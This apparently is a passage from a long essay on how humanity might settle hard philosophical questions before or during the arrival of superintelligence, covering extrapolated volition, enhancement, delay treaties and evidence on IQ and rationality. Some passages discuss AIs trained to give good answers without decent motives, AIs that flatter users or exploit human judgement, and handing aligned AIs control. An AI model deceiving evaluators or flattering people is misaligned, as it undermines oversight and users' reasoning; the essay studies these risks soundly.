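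In the essay's most modest scenario, AI models keep improving. The author places current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students, and expects later ones to argue better than the best human philosophers without gaining any new way to settle disputes. These AIs would make sensible decisions, but they would probably disagree with one another as philosophers do, and the author thinks humanity would still miss out on most of the value the future could have.

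Alternatively, philosophical competence may come with superintelligence by default, as it came with human intelligence. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) found that AI models' views on one debate about science were significantly more coherent than people's. Bentham's Bulldog is unsure whether superintelligence will bring philosophical competence, because careful reasoning might only make beliefs more consistent, which doesn't help if they started out wrong.

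The essay also describes two deliberate plans. One, the "escalating ladder", relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. Many readers can see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work, though few could match him. Human philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, whatever conclusions they reach, and developers would train the AIs to score higher. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on.

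How good AIs can become at philosophy this way depends on how much better than its own work each generation can recognise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every generation can recognise work 10% better than its own. After ten rounds, the AIs are about 2.6 times as good as the people who started. If the margin instead halves each round, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the AIs never get more than about 21% better than those people. Bentham's Bulldog would be a bit surprised if the margin ran out, but also sees a risk that the process could end in several different places. An ideal utilitarian, who maximises welfare, and an ideal Kantian, who puts duties first, might reason equally well and never agree.

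The author's favourite plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligences with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules of reasoning. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories. The superintelligences would compete on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting. People would then put the uncheckable questions to the winner.

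This gives philosophy a test that doesn't depend on philosophers' taste. But it can't distinguish between two constitutions that differ only in how they treat moral intuitions, because they would get the same score on everything else. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that morality may require the right starting intuitions, and suggests combining the views of several top scorers. People could also use several of these methods and trust the answers that the methods share.

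### Asking what people would want

An AI that is good at philosophy still needs a motive to act on what it finds. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could easily surpass people at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. But its designers would have to give it its original motives. One older plan covers both the philosophy and the motive by giving the AI the goal of working out what people would want if they thought better, and acting on that.

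Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with a man called Fred. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A doesn't really help him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is what he asks for, and his volition is what he would ask for if he knew better.

In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he has to stop Steve from hurting people, but in fact he just hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified by his decision if he became the kinder person he hopes to be. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

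Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would wish for with more knowledge, quicker minds, characters closer to the ones they hope to have and a longer shared upbringing, and it would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky names three things that should make it cautious:

- Spread is unpredictability, as when a person's wishes depend on decisions they haven't made yet.
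- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now.

Under these rules, the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. That would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI would stop and call a programmer.

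Yudkowsky wanted to avoid making the programmers' moral mistakes permanent. Someone who had programmed the accepted morality of 1800 into a superintelligence might have locked in slavery. CEV is therefore only an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure used first to find out what procedure people would want in its place. He revised the plan two days after writing it because he decided that some of his rules about agreement belonged in a possible future society and might make the starting procedure too hard to change. He later described the aim, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, as combining the possible "reflective equilibria" of the whole species. A person reaches reflective equilibrium when their principles no longer conflict with their judgements about particular cases.

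Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity. The builders specify a way for the AI to find the right values instead of writing them down themselves. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* presents this as a response to the problem that we may not know what we truly want or what is in our interest. He also proposed that we defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

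Even in 2004, Yudkowsky thought that designing a goal system that wouldn't wipe out humanity was harder than choosing the goal. This helps explain why he later favoured enhancement even though he had invented CEV, since CEV is of no use to anyone who can't make an AI pursue it.

### What the builders must settle first

With coherent extrapolated volition, programmers wouldn't have to write a complete moral theory, but they would still have to decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would start with every human now alive and let their combined volition decide whether to include chimpanzees, which would have no say in that decision.

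He considered extrapolating each person separately, but thought this would permanently commit humanity to one arrangement, because separate individuals would have no way to redesign the rules between them. A collective procedure can still turn itself into an individual one. He also worried that a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an ordinary adult, so an AI that consulted only the infant might turn it into something else entirely.

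The programmers also need a way to combine wishes. Yudkowsky suggests that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Whether it does depends on how the AI measures strength. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 want something with a strength of 1, and 10 people oppose it with a strength of 8. The opponents win by 80 to 60. If the programmers cap everyone's strength at 5, the opponents lose by 60 to 50. The AI could ask which measure people would prefer on reflection, but it would already need a measure to add up their answers.

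*Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world w, written U(w), as how good a person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI should choose the action a that maximises E[U(w) | do(a)], the expected value of the world given that action. But the formula doesn't specify how to work out what follows from "doing" an action, and philosophers disagree about this, especially when somebody else has already predicted what the agent will do. The essay proposes leaving decision theory to the AI as well, but the AI would need some way of making decisions while it looked for the right theory.

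The reflection might not lead everyone to the same conclusions. Yudkowsky says in a note on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the AI should then keep acceptable options open rather than choose between them. He also says that different starting procedures could settle into different final ones, each best by its own standard, and he doesn't mind as long as life is good under all of them. People who think a small philosophical error could waste most of the future have more reason to be concerned about those differences.

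One safeguard is a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Yudkowsky worries that such a judge could veto moral progress as well as disasters. An American from 1800 who looked at the year 2000 might have been horrified by interracial marriage, and even some opponents of slavery might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea.

Dai's general complaint in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (FAI is short for "friendly AI") was that designing a safe superintelligence involves many philosophical assumptions, which the AI may make permanent, although philosophers have almost never agreed on a final answer to any question. He was more afraid that the builders would solve a problem wrongly without noticing than that they would fail to solve it.

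The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that people can do many things without first defining them. Builders could aim for an AI that pursues what its users would have wanted if they had thought longer, which might include leaving them in control to make further choices. It is hard to test whether an AI does this, but Christiano regarded the question as mainly empirical. He added that when there are many ways to do something, they are unlikely to all require the same impossible step.

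Dai answered that each approach has its own hard problem. For this approach, the problem is defining "thought longer" or "remain in control" when the AI will inevitably influence what people choose. Christiano seems right that an AI might follow a good enough idea of reflection even if nobody has written it down. But an AI with a slightly wrong idea of reflection could rely on that same idea when checking it for errors, and so find none.

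### Why trust a person more than a machine?

Those who favour enhancement still have to explain why people should trust an enhanced philosopher more than an artificial one. Philosophy students write essays, get comments and improve until their teachers accept them as colleagues. The teachers have no answer key and can't see inside the students' heads. An AI on the escalating ladder would go through much the same process. In a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's call for enhancement, one participant cited the argument that anyone terrified of machines smarter than people should also be terrified of people with IQs above 300 and ordinary human drives for status.

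Another participant had already pointed out that enhancement tries to make people we presume to be aligned smarter, which is a problem in biology, while AI developers try to align systems they presume to be smart, which is a problem in computer science. Somebody else added that a language model may give kind answers for reasons unrelated to kindness, and that nobody knows what those reasons would lead to in a much smarter model.

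This affects how much a good performance proves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the candidates for an enhancement programme have decent motives, and that 95% of those candidates and 50% of the rest pass a long series of interviews. A candidate who passes has a 94% chance of having decent motives. Now suppose that only half of all AIs have decent motives, and that 95% of those and 90% of the rest pass the interviews, because developers have trained all of them to give good answers. Passing raises the probability that an AI has decent motives from 50% to just 51%.

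Better tests could close the gap. Researchers can copy an AI, put it through the same temptation a thousand times and examine its internal workings more closely than they could examine a person's. If a test passed 95% of AIs with decent motives and only 5% of the rest, an AI that passed would have a 95% chance of having decent motives. The presumption in favour of people also weakens as enhancement goes further, because nobody has experience of a person with an IQ of 300. The argument therefore favours people over AIs only when the people are modestly enhanced and nobody understands the AIs.

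Critics of enhancement also argue that if human motives can survive a large increase in intelligence, aligning AI should be easier than pessimists think. That may be true for an AI that already has the right motives, but developers can't tell whether it does. Even people with good motives can be wrong about consciousness or population ethics, and an enhanced philosopher's answers might be no easier to check than an AI's.

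### AI that helps people think

One compromise is for AI to help people reason but leave the conclusions to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to start building tools for this now, such as programs that check arguments and point out attempts at manipulation, forecasters with public track records, and tutors for politicians. They cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in a range of conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. They also suggest that people who have seen an AI answer checkable questions well might come to trust it on questions they can't check. This resembles Shulman's plan, except that a person still decides what to believe.

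Yudkowsky thought that when one human helps another, they shouldn't go beyond what the other person would readily agree to. He would call this keeping the distance short. If Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, his helper should accept that. An AI that explains the argument to Fred and waits for his answer follows the same rule. It doesn't need a formula for what Fred would think after reflection, because Fred does the reflecting.

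But the AI can still influence where Fred's reflection leads. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an AI adviser could flatter its users or encourage them to question their views, and could help a politician pursue selfish aims or refuse to. They want developers to set standards for this early. They also expect some decision-makers to follow only advice they already find appealing. One reader of the essay by Bentham's Bulldog predicted that a superintelligence will reject moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and that philosophers like Bentham's Bulldog will refuse to accept its conclusion. People might have no easy way to tell whether that refusal was stubbornness or good judgement.

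Good advice can't make people think much faster, either. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an explosion that packs a century of technological progress into a decade. They compare it to a century at the normal pace in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People who insist on understanding each argument before they act could fall behind rivals who let their AIs decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also look for ways to slow the explosion and postpone some decisions, such as a temporary agreement not to send settlers' probes beyond the Solar System.

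## The case for postponing the answers

Some writers would postpone philosophy's hard questions. They think humanity needs neither smarter people nor artificial philosophers to answer them before powerful AI arrives, as long as nobody does anything irreversible in the meantime. For example, people can go on arguing about what kinds of minds should live beyond the Solar System if nobody sends probes to start settlements there.

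### An AI that people can correct

Christiano defended a version of this view in a forum exchange with Dai. He disagreed with the older argument that humanity had to answer many philosophical questions before building advanced AI because the builders would have to lock the answers in. He argued that a corrigible AI, which accepts its users' corrections, doesn't need a finished theory of the good life. If its users are wrong about animal welfare, for example, the mistake does harm for as long as they hold it, but they can still change their minds and the AI will follow.

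Christiano accepted that not knowing the answers to philosophical questions does harm in the meantime, for example in deciding how to weigh haste against the risk of extinction, how to deal with the possibility of strange physics, and how to bargain effectively. But he tentatively thought that philosophical errors would do only modest damage over the next "subjective century". He was more confident that metaphilosophy and the control of AI are separate problems, so that worries about the first are no reason to stop work on the second.

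A subjective century is presumably a century's worth of thinking, however many calendar years that takes. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines AIs that think at 100 times human speed. They would get through a subjective century in one calendar year, so Christiano's reassurance might not cover much calendar time.

Dai's main worry was that AI would speed up some activities long before others. Computers have helped most with work that people understand mathematically, such as scientific calculation, proofs and chess, and he expected moral philosophy to be among the last to benefit. New technology would then force people to make decisions faster than philosophy could inform those decisions. Christiano thought Dai overestimated how uneven the speedup would be, but he wasn't sure.

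### The long reflection and viatopia

While Christiano's argument is about what an AI needs, Ord and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill have asked what society needs and promoted the idea of a long reflection. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) describes the long reflection as a period of safety in which humanity would debate the nature of the good life until it had worked out what the most flourishing society would be.

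MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, "viatopia", which is any intermediate state that puts society on track for a near-best future. A teenager who doesn't know what to do with their life can still see that a good education will keep their options open. Similarly, he thinks a society can pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would add conditions that help it choose well, including debates in which the better arguments win over time.

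MacAskill's exact definition is less cautious than this suggests. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society with an even chance of each would qualify. For people who don't think value comes in numerical amounts, he offers a stricter version that requires a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one.

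The commenter David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. His question has a good answer for some items on the list, because people with very different ideals can agree that a nuclear war would be bad for all of them. It is harder to answer for debates in which the better arguments win, because somebody has to know which arguments are better.

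Dai made this objection in the same discussion. He wrote that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that the vast majority seem to lack the cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He expected AI to make this worse, or at least not to help enough. He also thought that moral views are largely a way of competing for status, which few people will admit because doing so would lower their own. In his view, viatopia seems to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy convincing enough for everybody to accept. If he is right, people would have to answer one of the hardest questions before they could safely postpone the others.

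The objection weakens the hope that everyone will eventually agree more than it weakens the case for waiting. People who never agree about population ethics can still refrain from acting on any one theory. But the longer they wait without progress, the harder it becomes to persuade the impatient to keep waiting.

MacAskill notes that the reflection might not take long in calendar time, because superintelligence could do so much thinking. Kokotajlo points out that people will still think at their ordinary speed, which limits how quickly society can change even with fast AI advisers. A reflection of only a few years would therefore have to leave most of the thinking to machines, so it would depend on their philosophical competence, just as the AI-first approach does.

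### A treaty to buy time

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario subtitled "Plan A", describes in detail how governments might delay superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his colleagues present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it.

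The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the deal could work between governments that don't trust each other:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The team estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
2. They move the chips to data centres that both sides' auditors can inspect. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.
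3. In the early 2030s, they raise the permitted level of AI ability together, at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the best human experts, keep those AIs in guarded data centres and put them to work on alignment.
5. Around 2040, once they are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards, although Alexander says that this is for the sake of the story and that the AIs could wait until 2100 if they needed to.

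If nobody has solved alignment by then, the pause can continue indefinitely. The team puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. One reader doubted that people could live alongside millions of human-level AIs for ten years, with all the research public, and still have a choice about handing over power.

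Reversibility is one of the plan's four principles, but it mostly concerns computing power. If the deal collapsed after some years, the countries would start racing again, even faster, with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power as before. The plan is therefore to destroy the data centres built since the deal, which would return the race roughly to where it began. But this wouldn't restore the society of 2030, because by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs and AIs have discovered many of the ideas that people are fighting over. Destroying data centres also wouldn't keep people's values and institutions open to change, as a long reflection would require.

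### The place of philosophy and enhancement in Plan A

The plan does give philosophy a role. Alexander describes something between research and debate during the 2030s about which values the AIs should have, and how far they should obey governments or look for moral truths themselves. He expects each country to end up giving its AIs its own values, or leaving the choice to companies and individuals, while the AIs bargain over any conflicts. The plan postpones the answers until after 2040, when superintelligences would solve whichever philosophical problems have solutions.

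In a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a commenter asked how the AIs had become so good at philosophy, since the scenario makes it look as if this skill comes automatically with superintelligence. One author agreed that the skill might be very difficult to achieve and might not develop by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The author hoped that many people would have access to roughly human-level AIs for years and would make progress on the problem in that time.

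Enhancement has no comparable role. Another reader asked why it was missing even from Plan S, an alternative in which countries shut down AI development for much longer. An author replied that enhancement seemed less important than other people think. The author argued that society could prepare for superintelligence in other ways, such as better public reasoning or reliable lie detectors, and that enhanced children might race towards superintelligence faster. The author also admitted being somewhat reluctant to raise a subject that would annoy many readers.

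The reader answered that enhancement is what people would do with the extra time, and that nobody should make an important and irreversible decision while drunk or tired. The analogy slightly overstates the case for enhancement, because someone who is drunk has been sober before and knows that sobering up will help, whereas nobody has seen how a highly enhanced population makes decisions. But it does show a gap in the case for a long shutdown, whose supporters need some reason to expect that people will decide better at the end of it.

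### What can happen while people wait

Dai's other objections concern what people and their rivals do during the delay. In the discussion of Plan A, he asked what would stop people from telling obedient AIs to "keep me faithful" to some creed. Among billions of religious believers, somebody is bound to try it as soon as it works. Others might then copy them to prove their loyalty, and refusing might look half-hearted. Whole communities could lock in their values this way without a government deciding anything, while each AI did what its user asked.

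Another participant expected few people to make such commitments, and thought that even dogmatic societies would change over very long periods. They also proposed a rule that nobody may commit themselves permanently without some awareness of what they are giving up. The rule might help, but enforcing it would mean policing private conversations between people and their AIs. Someone would also have to decide how much awareness is enough, and people who disagree about religion will probably disagree about that too.

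Competition puts those who wait at a disadvantage. Dai pointed out that an approach like Christiano's has to build a competitive AI system around people who don't know what their values are, don't know how to find out, or wrongly think they already know. A country that wants to keep its options open has to keep stopping to ask whether it might regret each change, while one that wants only growth can tell its AIs to pursue it. At Alexander's growth rates, an economy growing by 150% a year would be about nine times as big after ten years as one that started at the same size and grew by 100% a year. Under Plan A, both sides limit their growth, so the cautious country can wait without falling behind only if the treaty holds.

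Dai also fears that AI could corrupt the deliberation. Human judgement is the only available test of progress on these questions, and it may be easier for an AI to exploit that judgement than to make progress. He cites reports of AIs that flatter their users or convince them that their bad ideas are good. People who discussed these questions with such advisers for ten years could end up more confident but further from the truth.

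Dai also favors delay, but he wants to postpone the AI itself, whereas Christiano would postpone only the answers. When another participant in a forum discussion described Dai's first choice as an AI pause combined with human enhancement, Dai didn't correct the description. If a pause proves impossible, he would seek good strategic advice from AI, which he suggests may matter even more than having AI that is good at philosophy.

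### How much a longer pause is worth

MacAskill also favours slowing the intelligence explosion, including a pause at human-level AI, but he thinks the first few months of delay bring most of the benefit. He argues that stretching an explosion from six months to a year is worth at least as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. His main reasons are that most research has diminishing returns and that even a short delay stops people from being taken by surprise.

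Dai replied that this may be wrong if a good future requires people to solve several problems. In his example, the chance of solving a problem after a pause of x years is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). The chance is 50% without a pause, and every ten years of pause halves the chance of failure. If there are four such problems and they are independent, the chance of solving them all is the chance of solving one raised to the fourth power.

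| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade adds half as much as the first if there is one problem, but slightly more than the first if there are four. This result assumes that the problems are separate. If a breakthrough in metaphilosophy would solve all four at once, the chances would look more like those in the middle column, and MacAskill would be closer to right. Dai adds that each generation of enhanced people could speed up the work, which would also make the later years more valuable.

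They also disagree about when to pause. One argument for waiting is that a pause could be perhaps ten times as useful once AI can help with the problems. Dai asked why there could be only one pause. An early pause would create the institutions and the precedent for a later one, and people could use the time to make the next AIs better at philosophy.

### Which of the three questions can wait?

Deciding how long to delay advanced AI already requires part of an answer to how to add up welfare, even though nobody can yet fill other galaxies with either human-sized minds or simpler ones. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, a ten-year delay would let 600 million people die, or 7.5% of the 8 billion now alive. Someone who counts only people now alive should accept the delay only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 7.5 percentage points,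 while someone who also counts trillions of possible future people would accept it for a tiny fraction of a point. Plan A makes this tradeoff less severe, because its human-level AIs would be curing diseases during the pause. Alexander hopes for a cure for cancer by 2035.

Logical uncertainty can probably wait until AIs start making binding bargains with one another. Until then, an AI can use a rough rule for claims it can't prove, and its makers can replace the rule if it works badly. In Plan A, the deadline would fall around 2040, when the AIs bargain over their countries' conflicting values. Governments could require that every bargain be cancellable, but each side would then value the other's promises less.

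The question of consciousness is the hardest of the three to postpone. People who doubt that an emulation of their brain would be conscious can decline to upload themselves, and a government could ban the procedure. But Plan A also involves putting a vast number of human-level AIs to work before anyone knows whether they can suffer. Kokotajlo expects their population to double once or twice a year. Between 2035 and 2040, it would grow 32-fold at the slower rate and about 1,000-fold at the faster one. If people discovered in 2041 that these AIs had been suffering, it would be too late for the ones already used. The only way to postpone the question without that risk is not to build such AIs, which is closer to Plan S.

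Somebody also has to enforce the delay. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and the other countries check that it does, which might work for chips and data centres. Judging by arms control, such arrangements last for decades at best. Alexander notes that the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Decades may not be enough, since Dai thought it fairly likely that the philosophy would need at least a century.

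Alexander's solution is for aligned AIs to take over the enforcement, since they could keep the peace for as long as the thinking takes. But they would still need to know what to forbid. The scenario's rules for space ban slavery and torture, but according to the scenario, it might take a superintelligence to work out exactly what those words cover. An AI can't enforce a ban on torture without some view of which beings can feel pain.

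## Does higher intelligence make better philosophers?

Delaying advanced AI would give people more time for questions such as which beings can feel pain, but the extra time is of little use if they can't make progress. Supporters of enhancement expect smarter people to make more progress. Whether those supporters are right depends on what has held philosophers back. Philosophers may not be intelligent enough, they may lack other traits or good methods, or some of their questions may have no answers. Raising IQ is the obvious remedy only if the problem is a lack of intelligence.

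### Problems that may be closed to human minds

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that human minds are "cognitively closed" to the solution of the mind–body problem, the problem of how a brain produces consciousness. A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and people can grasp physics, which a monkey can't. McGinn saw no reason to assume that people can grasp everything.

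He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and asked how anyone could discover it. Introspection shows people their experiences but not their neurons. Perception, even with the best scanner, shows them only objects in space. Theorising about the scans doesn't help either, in his view, because further physical concepts will always be enough to explain physical data. The missing property might be quite ordinary even though neither introspection nor perception can reveal it.

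The philosopher Phil Torres reports in *The Future of Philosophy is CYBORG* (2020) that McGinn later extended the claim to many of philosophy's other classic problems. McGinn speculated that these problems would be just as puzzling in a million years, and advised philosophers to accept their limits and work on smaller tasks, such as analysing concepts.

Torres would rather enhance philosophers themselves, using drugs, implants, genetic engineering or mind-uploading. Torres argues that most philosophers would do more good by helping to develop these technologies than by working on problems no one has been able to solve. In Torres's analogy, Ted lifts weights for years so that he can move a one-ton boulder, but he fails because human muscles and bones can't become strong enough. He could have moved it by pulling a lever if he had spent those years building a crane. Torres cites an estimate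 that repeated embryo selection could add nearly 130 IQ points, and suggests that the resulting people could use concepts that present brains never could.

The analogy makes the problem look easier than it is. Ted's arms and his crane both supply force, and he knows roughly how much force he needs. McGinn's limit comes from lacking the right kind of mental faculty. A person with superb eyesight can read smaller letters than other people but still can't see infrared light, because that would take a different receptor in the eye. Embryo selection mostly picks among genetic variants that people already carry. If John von Neumann had only introspection and perception to work with, so would a thousand people with his intelligence. An implant or a modified upload might add a new faculty, but its designers would have to find the right one by luck, because they wouldn't know what was missing.

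On the other hand, a large enough difference of degree can become a difference of kind. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and are made of much the same sorts of cells, yet people have language and mathematics. In the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant compares present humans to a programming language that is only just Turing complete, meaning it can in principle run any program, however awkwardly. If people are like that, they could in principle follow any argument, but some arguments might need more memory or more years than anyone has. Somebody in another forum discussion imagined an answer so long that students would forget the beginning before they reached the end. Greater intelligence would help with such limits.

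The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn that monkeys don't even understand the questions they can't answer, whereas people do. McGinn could reply that asking a question may take less ability than answering it. His claim that human minds can't answer some philosophical questions is also very hard to test, because bad methods would explain another thousand years of failure equally well. If he is right, his argument supports radical changes to the brain more than it supports the embryo selection that Dai proposed in 2011.

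### Achievement within the top 1%

If the limits are matters of degree, it should be possible to see whether very intelligent people achieve more than fairly intelligent ones. The best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), an American project that has followed gifted children since the 1970s. Its researchers gave children of 13 or younger the SAT, a university entrance test for people of about 17. Most tests for children are too easy to separate the very able from the exceptional, but the SAT is hard enough to do so. According to *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, 2010), a child needed only 390 of the 800 points on the mathematics part to be in the top 1%, which left 410 points for telling those children apart.

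Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, summarise what happened to more than 2,300 of these children over the next 25 or so years. They divided the children, who were all in the top 1%, into four groups by score. About 13% of the top group had obtained a patent, compared with about 5% of the bottom group and 1% of all Americans. The top group was also more likely to earn doctorates, publish research and have very high incomes. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold above which more ability stops mattering.

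They also describe 320 SMPY participants who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, nearly all of whom had estimated IQs of around 160 or more. Of these, 44% earned a doctorate and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. In a similar group of 259 from a programme at Duke University, the figures were 37% and 4.3%. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, found that 4.1% of a broader group of gifted children had tenure at a major research university four decades later. The groups that were a hundred times rarer therefore had less than twice the tenure rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the researchers had followed them for about ten fewer years.

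None of these outcomes measures philosophical competence. A patent shows that an examiner thought an invention was new, and tenure shows that colleagues valued somebody's work, but in philosophy those colleagues might all be wrong. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* says that the level of ability predicts how much people achieve, while the balance between mathematical, verbal and spatial ability, which a single score doesn't capture, predicts their field. In one SMPY sample of 563, people who published in the humanities or social sciences tended to have had stronger verbal than spatial ability at 13, while those who obtained patents showed the opposite pattern. A programme that selected embryos on a general score might therefore produce many more engineers than philosophers.

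The results are also weak evidence about the people whom advocates of enhancement have in mind. Nobody in these samples had a known IQ of 205, the level Benson-Tilsen aims for. Children who score very highly without intervention may also be unusually curious or have parents who encourage them, and raising IQ by changing genes wouldn't necessarily provide either advantage.

### Where IQ and rationality come apart

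Muehlhauser doubted whether rationality and philosophical skill, which are narrower than achievement, keep improving above an IQ of about 140. He had evidence on both sides. He thought it was a good sign that atheism becomes more common as IQ rises above 140. But he knew too many high-IQ people who would welcome an AI that simply maximised Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how hard something is to compress. Random noise scores very high on that measure, so a universe full of it would be close to the maximum.

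A reader then asked where the article Muehlhauser had linked to said anything about atheism and IQs above 140. The article didn't mention that link, but the study had found that the most prestigious scientists were more likely to be atheists than ordinary scientists were. Muehlhauser inferred the link to IQ from a separate belief that many of those prestigious scientists have IQs over 140, and he said that tracking down his sources for it would take hours. Even a solid correlation wouldn't have shown much, because atheism is a sign of philosophical skill only if atheism is correct.

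He had better evidence when he cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and Richard West compared university students' SAT scores with their performance on many reasoning problems. Across seven studies, the scores had almost no relation to many well-known biases, including anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate), honouring sunk costs, and judging a decision by its outcome. In another experiment, students with higher scores did better on some problems, such as judging whether a conclusion follows logically when they disbelieve it.

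Myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of one's own side, matters most for philosophy. Stanovich and West told some American students that a German car was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill people in the other car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. When other students were told the same about an American car, only about 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with high SAT scores were about as biased as the others. In later work with Russell Meserve, West and Stanovich found that cleverer people were as likely as others, if anything slightly more likely, to think themselves less biased than everyone else. This casts some doubt on Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, which relies on very intelligent people noticing when they are rationalising.

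Stanovich explains the pattern by separating the ability to reason from the disposition to use it. People taking an IQ test know that they face a problem and should try hard, but in ordinary life they have to notice for themselves that their first answer needs checking.

However, IQ and rationality are strongly correlated. When Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later combined many tasks into one long test of rational thinking, scores correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability. If that relationship were causal and stayed linear, someone who gained five standard deviations of intelligence would gain about 3.5 standard deviations of rationality, while their myside bias would hardly change. But Stanovich's subjects were mostly students, whose scores cover a narrower range than the whole population's, which tends to make correlations look weaker. The relationship could also become stronger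 or weaker long before an IQ of 175.

### What training does for philosophers

Philosophical training might remove these biases even if raw intelligence doesn't. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They asked 324 professional philosophers, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 non-academics to judge pairs of moral cases. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first case, somebody can save them by pulling a switch that sends the trolley towards one other person, and in the second, by pushing a man into its path. Most people think pushing is worse, but people who read about pushing first tend to judge the switch more harshly than people who read about the switch first.

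The order of the questions affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other two groups. This is surprising because many philosophers have taught these cases for years, and order shouldn't matter to someone with a settled view. The order also changed how many philosophers later endorsed general principles, such as that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. The philosophers seem to have picked principles to match judgements that the order had helped to produce.

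In a second experiment in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told some participants to stop and consider different versions of the case before answering. This didn't help, and neither did being familiar with the problem, having had a stable opinion beforehand or claiming expertise on that issue.

These experiments compared people with different training and didn't measure anyone's intelligence. They show that present philosophical training doesn't protect against one simple kind of error, at least in short questionnaires. We can't infer from them whether a much more intelligent person would be more consistent. Such a person might notice the inconsistency, or might just be quicker to invent a principle that hid it.

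Philosophers also disagree about the questions that matter here. David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey received answers from 1,785 philosophers. On each question below, the remaining respondents gave other answers or were undecided.

| Question | More popular answer | Less popular answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are there moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion? | Yes, 62% | No, 26% |
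| Is the mind entirely physical? | Yes, 52% | No, 32% |
| Does a person survive being uploaded? | No, 54% | Yes, 28% |
| In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing when somebody has predicted your choice, should you take both boxes? | Yes, 39% | No, 31% |

The average respondent was right on only about half of these questions if the more popular answer is always right, and on fewer if it isn't. We can't tell why from the survey, because we would expect this much disagreement if philosophers weren't clever enough, if they reasoned badly, or if the questions had no right answers.

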